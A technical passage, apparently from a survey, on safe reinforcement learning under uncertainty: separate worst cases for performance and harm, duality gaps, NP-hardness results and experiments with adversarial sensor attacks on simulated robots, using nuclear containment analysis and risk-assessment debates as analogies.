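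In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issued a guide for its reviewers, *Minimum Containment Pressure Analysis for Emergency Core Cooling System Performance Capability Studies*. It explains that water covers the core faster when the containment pressure is higher. The water has to displace the steam that the hot fuel produces, and steam escapes more easily at higher pressure because it is denser.

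Low pressure is therefore the cautious assumption for core cooling. *Appendix K to Part 50* of the federal energy regulations, as it stood in August 2026, says that the pressure used "shall not exceed a pressure calculated conservatively for this purpose". The calculation must include every installed system that reduces pressure. The 1975 guide tells reviewers to expect the largest possible free volume in the building, the coldest permitted cooling water, and all sprays and fan coolers at full capacity.

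High pressure is the cautious assumption when judging the building's strength. General Design Criterion 50, which the NRC restates in Regulatory Guide 1.216, requires the containment to withstand the calculated pressure and temperature of such an accident with sufficient margin and without leaking more than its design allows. The 1975 guide says the two analyses take their margins "in opposite directions", so engineers can't use the minimum-pressure analysis to design the building.

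The pressure at any moment of an accident can't be both the highest and the lowest possible. Each assumption is still justified, because the plant has to meet two fixed limits and a large margin on one can't make up for a breach of the other. NRC guidance on core cooling limits the calculated temperature of the metal tubes around the fuel to 2,200°F (about 1,200°C), and a stronger building doesn't cool those tubes. If both calculations are right, the real pressure lies between their extremes and the plant meets both limits. The *U.S. EPR Final Safety Analysis Report*, which covers one reactor design, applies both requirements to the same containment.

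Both requirements limit harm, so the two pressures don't by themselves justify judging performance under an easier set of worlds. But neither requires the plant to generate electricity during the accident, so it only has to do its main job within its normal operating range.

A reactor also shows how demanding a safe stop can be. After the chain reaction ends, radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel, so the plant needs water and cooling long after shutdown. Appendix K requires the calculation to use 1.2 times the fission-product heat given by a 1971 standard. It also normally requires assuming that the reactor had been running at 1.02 times its licensed power. Together, these margins raise the assumed heat by about 22 per cent.

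An analyst couldn't combine the two pressure calculations to estimate how much radioactivity an accident would release. The release depends on both fuel damage and leakage, which occur under the same pressure history. Low pressure slows the cooling of the fuel but also pushes less gas through any leak, while high pressure does the reverse. Taking the fuel damage from one calculation and the leakage from the other could greatly exaggerate the release.

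A similar problem can arise inside the core-cooling calculation. Appendix K requires the engineer to assume the most damaging single failure of core-cooling equipment, while the 1975 guide calls for assuming that every containment spray and fan works. If the single failure is the loss of a generator that powers both a core-cooling pump and a spray pump, these assumptions can't both be true. The guide allows the applicant to assume a different single failure and different water temperatures if they are shown to be the worst for the core-cooling model as a whole. Applied fully, this would give each limit its own worst world, chosen from those that could actually happen.

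### Compounded caution

Cautious assumptions can compound within a single estimate of harm. In *The Perils of Prudence*, Nichols and Zeckhauser (1986) criticize US agencies, above all the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), for combining such assumptions when they estimate cancer risks. An assessor might assume that a factory always runs at full capacity, that someone spends a whole lifetime outdoors at the most polluted spot, and that people react to the chemical like the most sensitive animals tested. If a risk is the product of five independent factors, and the assessor uses twice the expected value for each, the estimate is 2⁵ = 32 times the expected risk.

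An estimate that assumes high values for all five factors describes a possible but improbable world if the factors are independent, and may describe an impossible one if they are linked. In either case, a policy that stays within a fixed limit under this estimate is safe if each assumed value is an upper bound. But the test may reject other policies that are also safe.

Nichols and Zeckhauser worry more about comparisons between risks. Suppose chemical A is twice as dangerous as chemical B, but assessors overestimate A's risk by a factor of 2 and B's by a factor of 10. B will appear two and a half times as dangerous as A, and a regulator who acts on the estimates may lead people to switch from B to A. Nichols and Zeckhauser add that regulators examine new products more strictly than the existing ones they would replace. Refusing approval is a kind of stop, and it is safe only if the older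 product does no serious harm.

They propose that scientists attach probabilities to the competing estimates and that policy makers use the expected risk. Suppose one chemical causes cancer in 1 in 10,000 people a year. Another has a 95 per cent chance of being harmless and a 5 per cent chance of causing cancer in 1 in 1,000 people a year. The second chemical's worst case is ten times as bad, but its expected risk is 1 in 20,000, half the first chemical's.

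Hugh Conway, director of regulatory analysis at the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), replied in a 1987 letter headed *Risk Assessment at OSHA*. He wrote that OSHA used best estimates, not upper bounds, and doubted that subjective probabilities would improve decisions when so many steps were uncertain. Nichols and Zeckhauser answered that OSHA still made cautious assumptions at many important points. They conceded that assigning probabilities would be difficult and called it a long-term goal.

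Finkel (1989), in *Has Risk Assessment Become Too Conservative?*, accepts that uneven caution can distort priorities but thinks critics exaggerate the problem. Many uncertain quantities have a few very high values that pull up the average. In a sample of 5,000 Pennsylvania homes, the average radon level was about 10 picocuries per litre, though only about one home in five exceeded that level. A figure that looks pessimistic for a typical home can therefore be the right one for estimating total harm. Finkel also notes that assessments often leave out dangers, such as chemicals that people inhale from hot tap water, and differences in people's susceptibility. Caution elsewhere in an estimate may make up for these omissions.

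The omissions are a good reason for a margin, but they don't show that the margin is the right size. Finkel recommends reporting the whole range of risks with their probabilities, so that policy makers can choose openly how cautious to be. The EPA had cut its estimate of the cancer potency of methylene chloride, a solvent, by a factor of 9. An analysis by government researchers found that the agency might have had to raise the estimate by half instead to keep the chance of its being too low at only 5 per cent.

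## Why two worst worlds make good policies hard to compute

Once a designer has chosen a limit on harm and the worlds each score must cover, testing a given policy is usually manageable. If U is rectangular, a program can quickly find the policy's lowest performance and then its highest harm. Finding a good policy to test is much harder, and some published guarantees of finding one have turned out to be wrong or to need strong conditions.

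### One world, one return

An ordinary constrained MDP has only one world, which makes it easy to solve. Let n(s,a) be the expected discounted number of times that a policy takes action a in state s. Performance is the sum of r(s,a)n(s,a) over all states and actions, and harm is the sum of c(s,a)n(s,a). Performance minus weighted harm is therefore a single sum:

R(π) − λ(C(π) − d) = Σ n(s,a) [r(s,a) − λc(s,a)] + λd.

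The visit counts also obey linear equations. If μ(s) is the probability of starting in state s, the visits to s equal the starts there plus the discounted arrivals from elsewhere:

Σ n(s,a) = μ(s) + γ Σ p(s|s′,a′) n(s′,a′),

where the first sum runs over actions and the second over all states s′ and actions a′. The objective, the limit and these equations are all linear in n, so a computer can find the best policy by linear programming, a standard method that handles large problems efficiently.

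Linearity also justifies searching for the right penalty weight. For any λ ≥ 0, a policy π within the limit scores at least R(π), because λ(d − C(π)) can't be negative. The highest score over all policies is therefore an upper bound on the best permitted policy's performance. The dual value is the lowest of these bounds over all λ, and strong duality means it equals that performance. Strong duality holds in ordinary constrained MDPs under mild conditions, because the average of two policies' visit counts is always the visit count of some policy.

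With separate worst cases, the score becomes

min over w in U of R(π,w) − λ [max over w′ in U of C(π,w′) − d].

Kitamura and colleagues explain in their 2024 paper why the proof then fails. The same policy has different visit counts in different worlds. Performance uses one world's counts and harm uses another's, so their sum isn't the policy's return in any single world.

### A machine that may not stop

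*Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* proves that strong duality can fail, using a counterexample with two states, two actions and one uncertain probability. The following example has the same layout, with invented numbers and an invented harm.

A machine earns 50 units of performance and emits 50 units of smoke, which is the harm, in each step it runs. At each of these steps, the operator sends a stop signal with probability x. If the signal works, the machine idles for one step and then restarts. The signal works with probability q, and each value of q between one half and one is a different world. With a discount factor of one half, performance and harm are both 100/(1 + xq/2). Performance is lowest when the signal always works, and harm is highest when it works half the time.

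| Policy | Lowest performance | Highest harm |
|---|---|---|
| Never send the signal | 100 | 100 |
| Send it with probability 4/9 | 81.8 | 90 |
| Send it with probability 1/2 | 80 | 88.9 |
| Always send it | 66.7 | 80 |

If the limit on harm is 90, the best choice of x is 4/9, which guarantees a performance of 81.8. The dual value is 83.3, reached at λ = 5/3. At that weight, the policies "never" and "always" both score 83.3, and every other x scores less. "Never" scores highest when λ is smaller, and "always" scores highest when λ is larger. An algorithm that fully optimizes x for each λ will therefore switch between a policy that exceeds the limit and one that is needlessly cautious, without ever settling on 4/9.

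The problem is visible in the visit counts, because no single policy can match both the average performance and the average harm of "never" and "always". Their performance when the signal always works averages 83.3, which a single policy matches with x = 0.4. Their harm when the signal works half the time averages 90, which requires x = 4/9. If the operator knew how reliable the signal was, performance and harm would be equal, and the best permitted policy would reach exactly 90, the same as the dual value.

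### Gradients that cancel

Many learning algorithms improve a policy in small steps, each following the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the policy improves the score fastest. In an ordinary MDP this leads to a best policy if every state has some chance of being the starting state. Kitamura and colleagues found that it can fail when safety and performance have separate worst cases, even with only two worlds and the right value of λ.

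Their example treats poor performance as a cost, so both quantities should be low. It has four equally likely starting states and two actions, a₁ and a₂. Performance is worst in the first world and harm is worst in the second, for both of the policies below. With γ = 0.9 and λ = 1, their formulas give these totals, leaving out the limit, which is the same for every policy:

| Policy | Performance cost, first world | Harm, second world | Sum |
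|---|---|---|---|
| Always a₂ | 9.75 | 9.5 | 19.25 |
| Always a₁ | 7.25 | 9.75 | 17 |

Always choosing a₁ is better. But if the system normally chooses a₂ and tries a₁ once, in the state where the choice matters, it saves one unit of cost in the first world and adds one unit of harm in the second. The two gradients cancel, so the algorithm does not change the policy. a₁ is better only when the system chooses it consistently, because it then saves a unit of cost every second step but still adds only one unit of harm.

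If we also make a₂ slightly less harmful, by δ per step, the flat spot becomes a strict local minimum, so every small change makes the score worse. Kitamura and colleagues' first theorem gives such an example for every discount factor γ, with a score at least 3γH/16 above the lowest possible, where H = 1/(1 − γ) is the largest total either cost can reach. For γ = 0.9, this bound is about 1.7. Their proof sets δ = γ/4, which gives only γH/16, but δ = γ/12 gives the theorem's figure.

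### Following one gradient at a time

Their proposed remedy was the epigraph form, a standard device in optimization that turns the objective into another limit. The designer picks a target v for performance and looks for the policy that minimizes the larger of two shortfalls:

max { v − min over w of R(π,w),  max over w′ of C(π,w′) − d }.

If the result is zero or less, some policy achieves the target v within the limit, and the designer can raise v. If it is positive, the designer lowers v. Each step halves the range of possible targets, which soon narrows to the best guarantee.

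Suppose the machine's target is 80. "Never" exceeds the harm limit by 10 and beats the target by 20, so the algorithm follows the gradient for harm and sends more stop signals. "Always" misses the target by 13.3 and is 10 below the harm limit, so the algorithm follows the gradient for performance and sends fewer. Any x between 4/9 and 1/2 meets both requirements. No x can meet a target of 85, and repeated halving leads to 81.8. The method never adds the two gradients, so they can't cancel as they did before.

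Kitamura and colleagues originally claimed that this search would always find a nearly optimal policy. They withdrew the claim in an erratum because their proof had replaced a set of gradients with the set of all their averages. The erratum includes a one-line counterexample in which y is either −1 or 1, and an opponent chooses x between −1 and 1 to make xy as large as possible. The opponent can always reach 1. But if y can also be any average of −1 and 1, it can be 0, and then xy is 0 for every x. Similarly, two worlds' gradients can average to zero at a bad policy, even though either gradient alone would show how to improve it. The epigraph form of the problem and the example of cancelling gradients are both still correct.

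In a 2026 paper, Kitamura and a different group of colleagues showed that the mistake matters in practice. Their example has three states, two worlds and no limit on harm. One policy has a worst-case cost of 0.1, while another has a worst-case cost of 0.505 but is a strict local minimum. The two worlds are mirror images, and the second policy has the same cost in both. Changing that policy slightly in one state lowers its cost in one world but raises it more than nine times as much in the other, so its worst-case cost rises. An algorithm that starts at this policy and takes small steps stays close to it.

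So following one gradient at a time doesn't remove the problem, since a tie between two worlds can trap an algorithm that uses only one score. The 2026 paper also gives two conditions, either of which rules out such traps if every state can be a starting state. The first is that each policy has only one worst set of transition probabilities. The second is that one of each policy's worst worlds gives the highest future cost for every state and action at once. Rectangular sets satisfy the second condition when there is only one cost, but may not when there are several.

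### How many limits make the problem hard

The 2026 paper proves that deciding whether any policy meets all the limits on harm is NP-hard, even with rectangular transitions. This means no method can solve the problem quickly in general unless every problem in the class NP can also be solved quickly.

The proof translates a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a robust constrained MDP. The puzzle gives a list of clauses, such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true", and asks whether some assignment of true and false satisfies them all. In the translation, nature first sends the system to one of the clauses. The system chooses one of that clause's three variables to rely on, moves to that variable's state and chooses true or false there. Each clause has its own cost function, whose limit is met only if the system can rely on a variable it has set to the value the clause requires. A policy that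 meets every limit therefore solves the puzzle.

This proof uses one limit per clause, so the number of limits grows with the puzzle. With a single limit and rectangular transitions, it is easy to decide whether any policy meets the limit, because minimizing the worst-case harm is an ordinary robust MDP problem. The proof doesn't show how hard it is to find the best policy when there is one performance score and one limit, as with the delivery vehicle. A companion result holds with only one cost function, but its set of worlds isn't rectangular and grows with the puzzle.

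Allowing small violations doesn't make the problem much easier. If the puzzle has no solution, every policy exceeds some limit by at least γ²/(2(2 − γ)), which is about 0.37 for γ = 0.9. A method that kept every violation below that amount would therefore still solve the puzzle.

The proof assumes stationary policies, which have no memory. A policy that remembered which clause it came from could set the variable differently each time and meet every limit in these examples. So the result doesn't show that good policies with memory are hard to find, though they may be for other reasons.

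### Which guarantees survive

Ganguly, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees*, avoid the repeated search for a target. They minimize

max { K(π)/λ,  largest excess over any limit },

where K(π) is the worst-case performance cost. Here λ divides the performance cost, so a large λ gives priority to harm. If λ = 2H/ε, the performance term is at most ε/2, and a policy that exceeds a limit by ε scores worse than any permitted policy. On their four test problems, the method ran about two to six times as fast as the epigraph method.

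Their main theorem says that the method finds a policy within every limit, and within ε of the best performance, after a number of steps proportional to 1/ε². The theorem doesn't contradict the hardness result, because it rests on three assumptions:

- The best policy stays below every limit by a known margin.
- For some β below 1, γ times any transition probability in U is at most β times the corresponding probability in the simulator.
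- One policy minimizes the combined score from every starting state.

The second assumption is much stricter than Ganguly and colleagues' description suggests. They say it rules out events that are impossible in the simulator, but it also prevents any transition from being more than 1/γ times as likely as in the simulator. For γ = 0.99, a tyre that slips on 10 per cent of corners in the simulator could slip on at most about 10.1 per cent in any world. The 3-SAT examples violate this assumption once there are enough clauses, because nature can send the system to any clause with certainty.

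They can break the third assumption too. Suppose one clause needs x to be true and another needs it to be false. For a system that starts in the state for x, the best compromise is a coin toss. A system that starts at the beginning may have to commit to one value, because other variables can satisfy some of the clauses. A second theorem does not require the safety margin, but it allows violations of up to ε and takes a number of steps proportional to 1/ε⁴. It still relies on the other two assumptions.

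The rectified method, from the paper that proved the duality gap, doesn't use λ. It improves performance while the limits hold and reduces harm when one is broken. The 2026 result doesn't affect the paper's counterexample to strong duality. The method's convergence guarantee holds only under further conditions, and matches the best-known rate only when U is small enough. The guarantee can't extend to solving every rectangular problem with many limits quickly unless 3-SAT can also be solved quickly. Ganguly and colleagues also argue that a robust version of the method it adapts may not be guaranteed to finish in a finite number of steps.

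In *Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality* (Zhang, Panaganti and colleagues, 2024), strong duality holds because the operator can pick a policy at random at the start of each run and keep it until the end. For the machine, a fair coin toss between "never" and "always" guarantees an expected performance of 83.3 with an expected harm of at most 90, which closes the duality gap. But half of these runs use a policy whose harm is 100, so the method works only when the limit is on average harm.

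Zhang and colleagues define the value of a mixture of policies as the average of the policies' worst-case values. This treats the worst-case world as if it could depend on which policy is drawn. Suppose one policy has performance 10 on clear roads and 5 on ice, and another has 5 on clear roads and 10 on ice. Choosing between them by a fair coin toss gives an expected performance of 7.5 on either road, but the definition gives 5. The definition therefore provides a valid guarantee that may be too low.

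Kitamura and colleagues (2024) object that averaging policies doesn't average their returns. This is true if the system averages the action probabilities and randomizes again at every step. For the machine, that means x = 1/2, which guarantees a performance of only 80. The objection doesn't apply if the system draws a policy once and keeps it, as Zhang and colleagues specify.

Their duality theorem, which requires some policy to be strictly within every limit, therefore still holds. The hard step is finding the best policy for a given set of weights, which their algorithm must do in every round. In the 3-SAT examples with equal weights, this means satisfying as many clauses as possible, which is also NP-hard. Zhang and colleagues show that a common class of step-by-step methods can't solve this task in general.

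They do solve the problem in one special case. In each step, nature takes control with probability β and can send the system to any state, including a failed state that it never leaves. They express safety as a reward that must stay above a threshold, and the failed state earns neither performance reward nor safety reward. Sending the system there is therefore the worst outcome for both scores, so they share a worst world and the problem reduces to an ordinary constrained MDP with discount factor γ(1 − β). This result depends on treating safety as a reward. If harm were instead a cost that stopped accumulating after a failure, the failed state would be the worst for performance but the best for safety, and the two worst worlds would differ again.

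### Two upper bounds on the best guarantee

Because the best policy may be out of reach, it helps to know how much better it could be than the one a designer has found. Both the joint and the separate worst cases provide an upper bound. For a policy π and a weight λ ≥ 0, define

J(π,λ) = min over w of [R(π,w) − λ(C(π,w) − d)]

S(π,λ) = min over w of R(π,w) − λ[max over w′ of C(π,w′) − d].

J is the robust Lagrangian, a joint worst case, so it is never below S. This remains true after taking the highest value over all policies and then the lowest over all λ. If π also meets the limit in every world, the bracket in S is zero or negative, so S(π,λ) is at least the policy's lowest performance. Therefore

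joint dual value ≥ separate dual value ≥ best guaranteed performance.

For the machine, these values are 90, 83.3 and 81.8. Performance equals harm in every world, so at λ = 1 they cancel and every policy scores 90, including the one that never sends a stop signal and causes harm of 100. The joint dual value is therefore 90, because the best joint score is higher at any other weight.

The separate bound is tighter but harder to compute. It requires maximizing S over all policies, and an algorithm stuck at a poor policy will return a number too low to be a bound. The joint bound only requires solving a robust MDP with reward r − λc. When U is rectangular, the usual recursion solves this MDP, even with many limits, and any λ gives a valid bound.

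A designer with a fixed limit can therefore use the joint score to see how much improvement is still possible, but should accept or reject a policy by its separate worst cases. Suppose the designer of the machine has found x = 1/2, which keeps harm below 90 and guarantees a performance of 80. The joint bound shows that no permitted policy can guarantee more than 10 units above that, and the separate bound lowers this maximum gain to 3.3 units.

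## Experiments in safe reinforcement learning: what each adversary reveals

When the worst-case world for a policy is too hard to compute, researchers usually train an adversary, a second program that searches for conditions in which the policy does badly. The conditions it finds depend on what it is trained to make worse. An adversary trained to lower performance can miss serious harm, because in many simulated tasks a policy does the most harm when it performs best.

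### Tempting policies

*On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Observational Perturbations* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2022) explains why this happens. In its experiments on simulated robots, an attacker can add an error of limited size to the observation the policy acts on at every step, but can't change the robot or its surroundings. Each rule for choosing errors is a world, and U contains every rule that keeps the errors within the size limit.

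A policy is called tempting if, with no attack, it earns more reward than the best policy that stays within the limit on harm. Every tempting policy therefore breaks the limit. Suppose the delivery vehicle's road is always clear and the limit is d = 3. An operator who picks policy B at random on one day in three, and policy A on the rest, gets an average reward of 7.3 and an average harm of exactly 3. No permitted mixture of the two earns more. Policy B alone has a reward of 10 and a harm of 5, so it is tempting.

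When tempting policies exist and the system can choose between policies at random, the best permitted policy causes exactly as much harm as the limit allows. If it caused less, the operator could follow a tempting policy slightly more often and earn more. Even a small disturbance can therefore push harm over the limit.

Liu and colleagues built two attackers on this basis. The maximum-cost attacker chooses the sensor errors that raise harm the most. The maximum-reward attacker chooses the errors that raise reward the most. Ordinary training also aims to raise reward, but the attack can make the robot unsafe because false observations make it behave as if it were following a different policy. If that policy earns more than the best permitted one, it is tempting and must break the limit. The attack is also hard to notice, because an operator who monitors only reward sees no drop.

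An attacker that lowers reward can make a robot safer. In the Run task, robots earn reward for speed and incur a cost when they exceed a speed limit or cross a boundary. Errors that slow a robot down reduce its reward but also keep it below the speed limit. Liu and colleagues tested an older attack that picks the errors that most change the robot's choice of action. It lowered reward effectively but often failed to raise harm, and in one task it raised harm less than random errors did.

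### What the attackers found

The attacked policies were trained with PPO-Lagrangian, a standard algorithm that adjusts a penalty weight to enforce a limit. Besides Run, the experiments used a task called Circle, which rewards robots for running around a circle but requires them to stay inside a zone too small to contain it. Each entry below gives reward and then harm, averaged over 50 runs for each of five random seeds. The "risky-state" attack improves on the older one by acting only when expected future harm is high.

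| Task | No attack | Risky-state attack | Maximum-cost attack | Maximum-reward attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, Run | 561 and 0.2 | 559 and 3.7 | 625 and 184 | 625 and 184 |
| Drone, Run | 346 and 0 | 345 and 1.8 | 340 and 79 | 359 and 79 |
| Ant, Run | 703 and 1.3 | 702 and 2.5 | 693 and 66 | 714 and 121 |
| Car, Circle | 447 and 1.3 | 407 and 22 | 248 and 39 | 296 and 89 |
| Drone, Circle | 707 and 4.6 | 635 and 29 | 153 and 24 | 122 and 20 |
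| Ant, Circle | 187 and 4.5 | 185 and 5.3 | 186 and 67 | 232 and 81 |

The car in the Run task behaves like policy B. Its lowest reward, 559, comes with a harm of only 3.7, and its highest harm, 184, comes with its highest reward. An evaluator who measured harm only in the world with the lowest reward would report about a fiftieth of the harm that another attack can cause. With a penalty weight of 1, the separate score is 559 − 184 = 375, while the worst combined score under any single attack in the table is 441.

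The table also shows that the attackers don't find true extremes. A perfect maximum-cost attacker would cause at least as much harm as any other attacker with the same error limit. But the maximum-reward attacker clearly caused more harm than the one tested in three of the six tasks, and the risky-state attack did so in a fourth. The maximum-reward attacker also failed to maximize reward with the drone in Circle, where it cut reward from 707 to 122, even though adding no errors would have kept it at 707.

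One likely reason is that both attackers choose errors one step at a time, using learned estimates of future reward and harm. Those estimates can be wrong, and they assume the attack stops after the current step. The highest harm in such a table is therefore a lower bound on the real maximum. A tester who wants to check a fixed limit should run several attacks with different goals and keep the highest harm any of them produces, even if that attack had another purpose.

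Liu and colleagues then trained new policies while the attackers were active. In theory, a policy that stays within the limit under a perfect maximum-cost attacker is safe under every attacker in U. For the car in Run, training against the maximum-cost attacker cut harm under both attacks to almost nothing and reduced the reward without an attack by a tenth, to 506. In Circle, the same training reduced the car's reward without an attack by about 40 per cent, to 270, and harm was 1.4 under the maximum-cost attack but 9.0 under the maximum-reward attack. Training against the maximum-reward attacker gave a similar reward in Circle, with harm of 2.2 under the maximum-cost attack and 1.7 under the maximum-reward attack.

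### Worn and altered machines

The altered simulators of Mankowitz and colleagues are a weaker adversary because they don't react to the policy. The six tasks involved a two-legged walker, a four-legged robot, and a cart that has to swing up a pole and keep it balanced. Each task had a limit on how often the machine moved in a risky way, such as turning a joint too fast. The simulators varied the mass of the pole, the friction in the cart's parts, or the length of a thigh, shin or torso.

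The robust methods trained on three settings of each machine, including the normal one, and were tested on nine or ten others. Many of the test settings lay well outside the training range. For example, the walker's torso length ranged from 0.30 to 0.34 in training and from 0.42 to 0.57 in testing, so even a perfect solution to the training problem would have guaranteed nothing at the test lengths.

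Mankowitz and colleagues added each objective to two learning algorithms, D4PG and DMPO. The penalized return is the return minus 1,000 times the overshoot, which is the amount by which average harm exceeds the limit, or zero if it doesn't. A perfect return is 1,000, so an overshoot of 0.1 subtracts a tenth of a perfect return.

| Worst case used in training | D4PG: return | D4PG: overshoot | D4PG: penalized return | DMPO: return | DMPO: overshoot | DMPO: penalized return |
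|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 673 | 0.18 | 491 | 599 | 0.19 | 411 |
| Return only | 708 | 0.17 | 542 | 686 | 0.19 | 500 |
| Harm only (RC) | 684 | 0.11 | 579 | 674 | 0.12 | 556 |
| Both, separately (R3C) | 734 | 0.10 | 635 | 752 | 0.10 | 653 |

R3C came first on every measure. Training on the worst return alone barely improved safety, while training on the worst harm cut the overshoot by more than a third. That reduction is better supported than R3C's lead over RC. With D4PG, the lead is 50 points of return and 0.01 of overshoot, both smaller than the standard deviations of about 80 points and 0.05. Although R3C is a worst-case method, the figures are averages over all tasks and test settings, with five random seeds, so they don't show worst-case performance. An average overshoot of 0.10 is also large, given that five of the six limits were 0.1 or 0.115.

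A preliminary experiment suggests why R3C's separate pessimism didn't lower its return. Mankowitz and colleagues took policies trained on normal machines and tested them on increasingly altered ones. Return fell and overshoot rose together as the alterations grew. The most altered machine was therefore close to the worst case for both, so it made little difference whether an algorithm searched for the two worst cases separately or jointly. In Liu and colleagues' Run task, by contrast, the most harmful attacks usually left reward unchanged or raised it.

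In one task, where the walker's thigh length varied, both R3C and RC kept harm far below the limit. Mankowitz and colleagues take this as a sign that robust training may be overly conservative. The compromise based on average return scored a penalized return of 601 with D4PG. It did well when alterations were small but tended to do worse when they were large.

### One criterion's worst world against the joint worst case

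Bossens compared policies trained in three kinds of worst-case world: the one with the lowest performance ("robust value"), the one with the highest harm ("robust constraint") and the one with the lowest combined score ("robust Lagrangian"). He also tested a version of the robust Lagrangian in which the adversary gradually became harsher, and a method that used no worst case.

In the inventory task, a shop buys stock to meet uncertain demand, and harm is the number of items it buys above a purchasing limit. In the navigation tasks, an agent crosses a five-by-five grid and incurs harm on marked cells. Scores are penalized returns, so higher is better.

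| Test | Robust Lagrangian | Adversarial version | Robust value | Robust constraint | No worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory management | 31.8 ± 26.3 | −3058.6 ± 1341.6 | −3843.1 ± 1567.9 | −7812.0 ± 2148.4 | −3977.0 ± 1243.6 |
| Safe Navigation 1A | −190.5 ± 9.2 | −76.7 ± 20.2 | −4825.8 ± 4537.9 | −200.0 ± 0.0 | −133.6 ± 20.2 |
| Safe Navigation 2A | −316.8 ± 282.0 | −48.1 ± 9.7 | −275.7 ± 224.0 | −30.6 ± 8.1 | −259.1 ± 218.3 |
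| Safe Navigation 2B | −1451.0 ± 221.9 | −1437.2 ± 107.4 | −1825.0 ± 391.8 | −1259.3 ± 101.2 | −1681.6 ± 421.2 |

The penalty is 500 points for each unit of harm above the limit. Bossens chose 500 because it was the highest value the Lagrange multiplier could reach in training, so it reflects the training setup rather than an estimate of how bad the harm is. At that weight, the score mostly measures how far a policy exceeds the limit. A shop with no profit would have to exceed the limit by almost 16 units to score −7812.

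Safe Navigation 2A has a harm limit of 0.4, which Bossens raises to about 0.63 in the test because later harm isn't discounted there. An agent that enters one red cell in every run, for a harm of 1, loses about 185 points. A few such mistakes can change a method's average considerably, which may be why some of the spreads are nearly as large as the averages. The robust constraint method clearly did better than its score in other tests would suggest, but the robust Lagrangian (−316.8 ± 282.0) is hard to distinguish from the method with no worst case (−259.1 ± 218.3).

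The failures in Safe Navigation 1A are more informative than the rankings. A run lasts 200 steps unless the agent reaches its goal. The robust constraint policy scored −200 with no variation, and Bossens reports that it stayed within the limit but never found a path to the goal. The robust value policy also failed to reach the goal, and it broke the limit. Bossens attributes such results to the difficulty of learning when the agent faces the worst world from the start. The method with no worst case beat every robust method except the adversarial version, which had an easier start.

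Training in the most harmful world produced the best policy in Safe Navigation 2A and 2B. Bossens explains that avoiding harm was harder than finding the goal in those tasks. But in inventory management, the same approach did worst of the robust methods. Two methods with the same joint objective scored 31.8 and −3058.6 in that task, so the choice of training algorithm can matter at least as much as the choice of worst world.

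None of Bossens's methods optimizes performance and harm against separate worst cases. Robust value and robust constraint each measure performance and harm in the same world, and the table compares these two methods with one that uses a joint worst case. It gives no evidence about how R3C would have done on these tasks. *Mirror Descent Policy Optimisation for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) develops the joint approach further by training the policy and an adversary against each other on the Lagrangian, and reports significant improvements in test performance.

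### A cost-only attacker and a joint attacker on the same policies

Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *TCRL*, come closest to directly testing how the adversary's goal affects the result. They attacked the same trained policies with Liu and colleagues' maximum-cost attacker and with a new one that minimizes reward minus harm, where harm is multiplied by a penalty weight below 1. The new attacker is also "temporal-coupled", meaning that the sensor errors it introduces can't change abruptly from one step to the next, although the permitted change grows as the attack goes on. The results below are for policies with no robust training, again with reward first.

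| Task | No attack | Maximum-cost attack | Joint attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, Circle | 808 and 7.8 | 904 and 76 | 631 and 75 |
| Ball, Run | 1132 and 4.6 | 1209 and 11 | 1058 and 242 |
| Car, Circle | 175 and 0.2 | 197 and 26 | 151 and 2.7 |
| Car, Run | 814 and 0 | 882 and 282 | 684 and 31 |

In all four tasks, the maximum-cost attack raised reward and the joint attack lowered it. For the car in Run, the joint attack found only about a ninth of the harm that the maximum-cost attack found. This follows from its objective. At a weight of 0.5, the joint attack's result is worth 668 to the operator and the maximum-cost result 741, so the joint attack is worse for the operator. The order reverses once the weight exceeds about 0.79. As the theory predicts for a low weight, an operator with a fixed limit on harm who ran only the joint attack would have missed most of the harm.

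With the ball in Run, the joint attack found more than twenty times as much harm as the maximum-cost attack, which was designed to find it. Both attacks had the same limit on the size of each error, so the maximum-cost search must have missed a much worse world. Some of the other differences in the table may also come from search quality or the coupling between steps, not just the attackers' goals.

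Xu and colleagues' own method, TCRL, trains a policy using an estimate of its worst-case harm and two constraints on how rewards vary over time. Under the joint attack, it had the lowest harm in every task. The largest reduction the paper reports, 190-fold, is relative to a policy trained on random errors. In the same task, a policy trained against the maximum-cost attacker had a harm of 0.36, twice TCRL's 0.18.

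The joint attack also raised TCRL's reward in all four tasks, for example from 760 to 900 for the car in Run. Xu and colleagues explain that the policy gives up reward for safety in normal conditions and that this caution becomes an advantage under attack. But the attack was meant to lower reward, and leaving the sensors alone would have kept it at 760. Since harm was only 0.18, the combined score was much better than it would have been without the attack. TCRL's results under this attack are therefore not worst-case results, and they may make the method look safer than it is.

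The ranking reverses under the maximum-cost attack. TCRL did more harm than the policy trained against that attacker in all four tasks, including the ball in Circle (15.6 against 8.6). A three-page conference abstract by Xu and colleagues tabulates only the joint attack, under which TCRL did less harm on that task (3.8 against 25.3). The abstract therefore doesn't show the reversal, though it links to a longer version with more experiments.

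Taking the lowest reward and the highest harm separately across all tested conditions gives a more balanced comparison. TCRL's lowest reward is higher in every task. Its highest harm is lower with the ball robot (15.6 against 25.3 in Circle and 6.6 against 29.3 in Run) but higher with the car (7.6 against 5.4 in Circle and 0.7 against 0.4 in Run). Even with ten random seeds, the standard deviations are often as large as these differences in harm.

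### Training with one adversary or two

One way to train for separate worst cases is to use an adversary for each. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dual Robustness*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2023) trained one adversary to break safety and another to reduce performance. Safety must hold at every moment, so the method first looks for the states from which some policy can stay safe whatever the adversary does. Inside that region, the system pursues reward without leaving. Outside it, a violation may be unavoidable, so the system only tries to make the violation smaller. They report high performance and lasting safety with no adversary and under each of the two adversaries.

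Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh (2026), in *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees*, use one adversary for a problem that has two. They point out that the worst adversary for reward need not be the worst for safety, and that the usual Lagrangian method can fail for this reason. They then train against a single adversary that minimizes

R(π,w) − λ max(0, C(π,w) − d),

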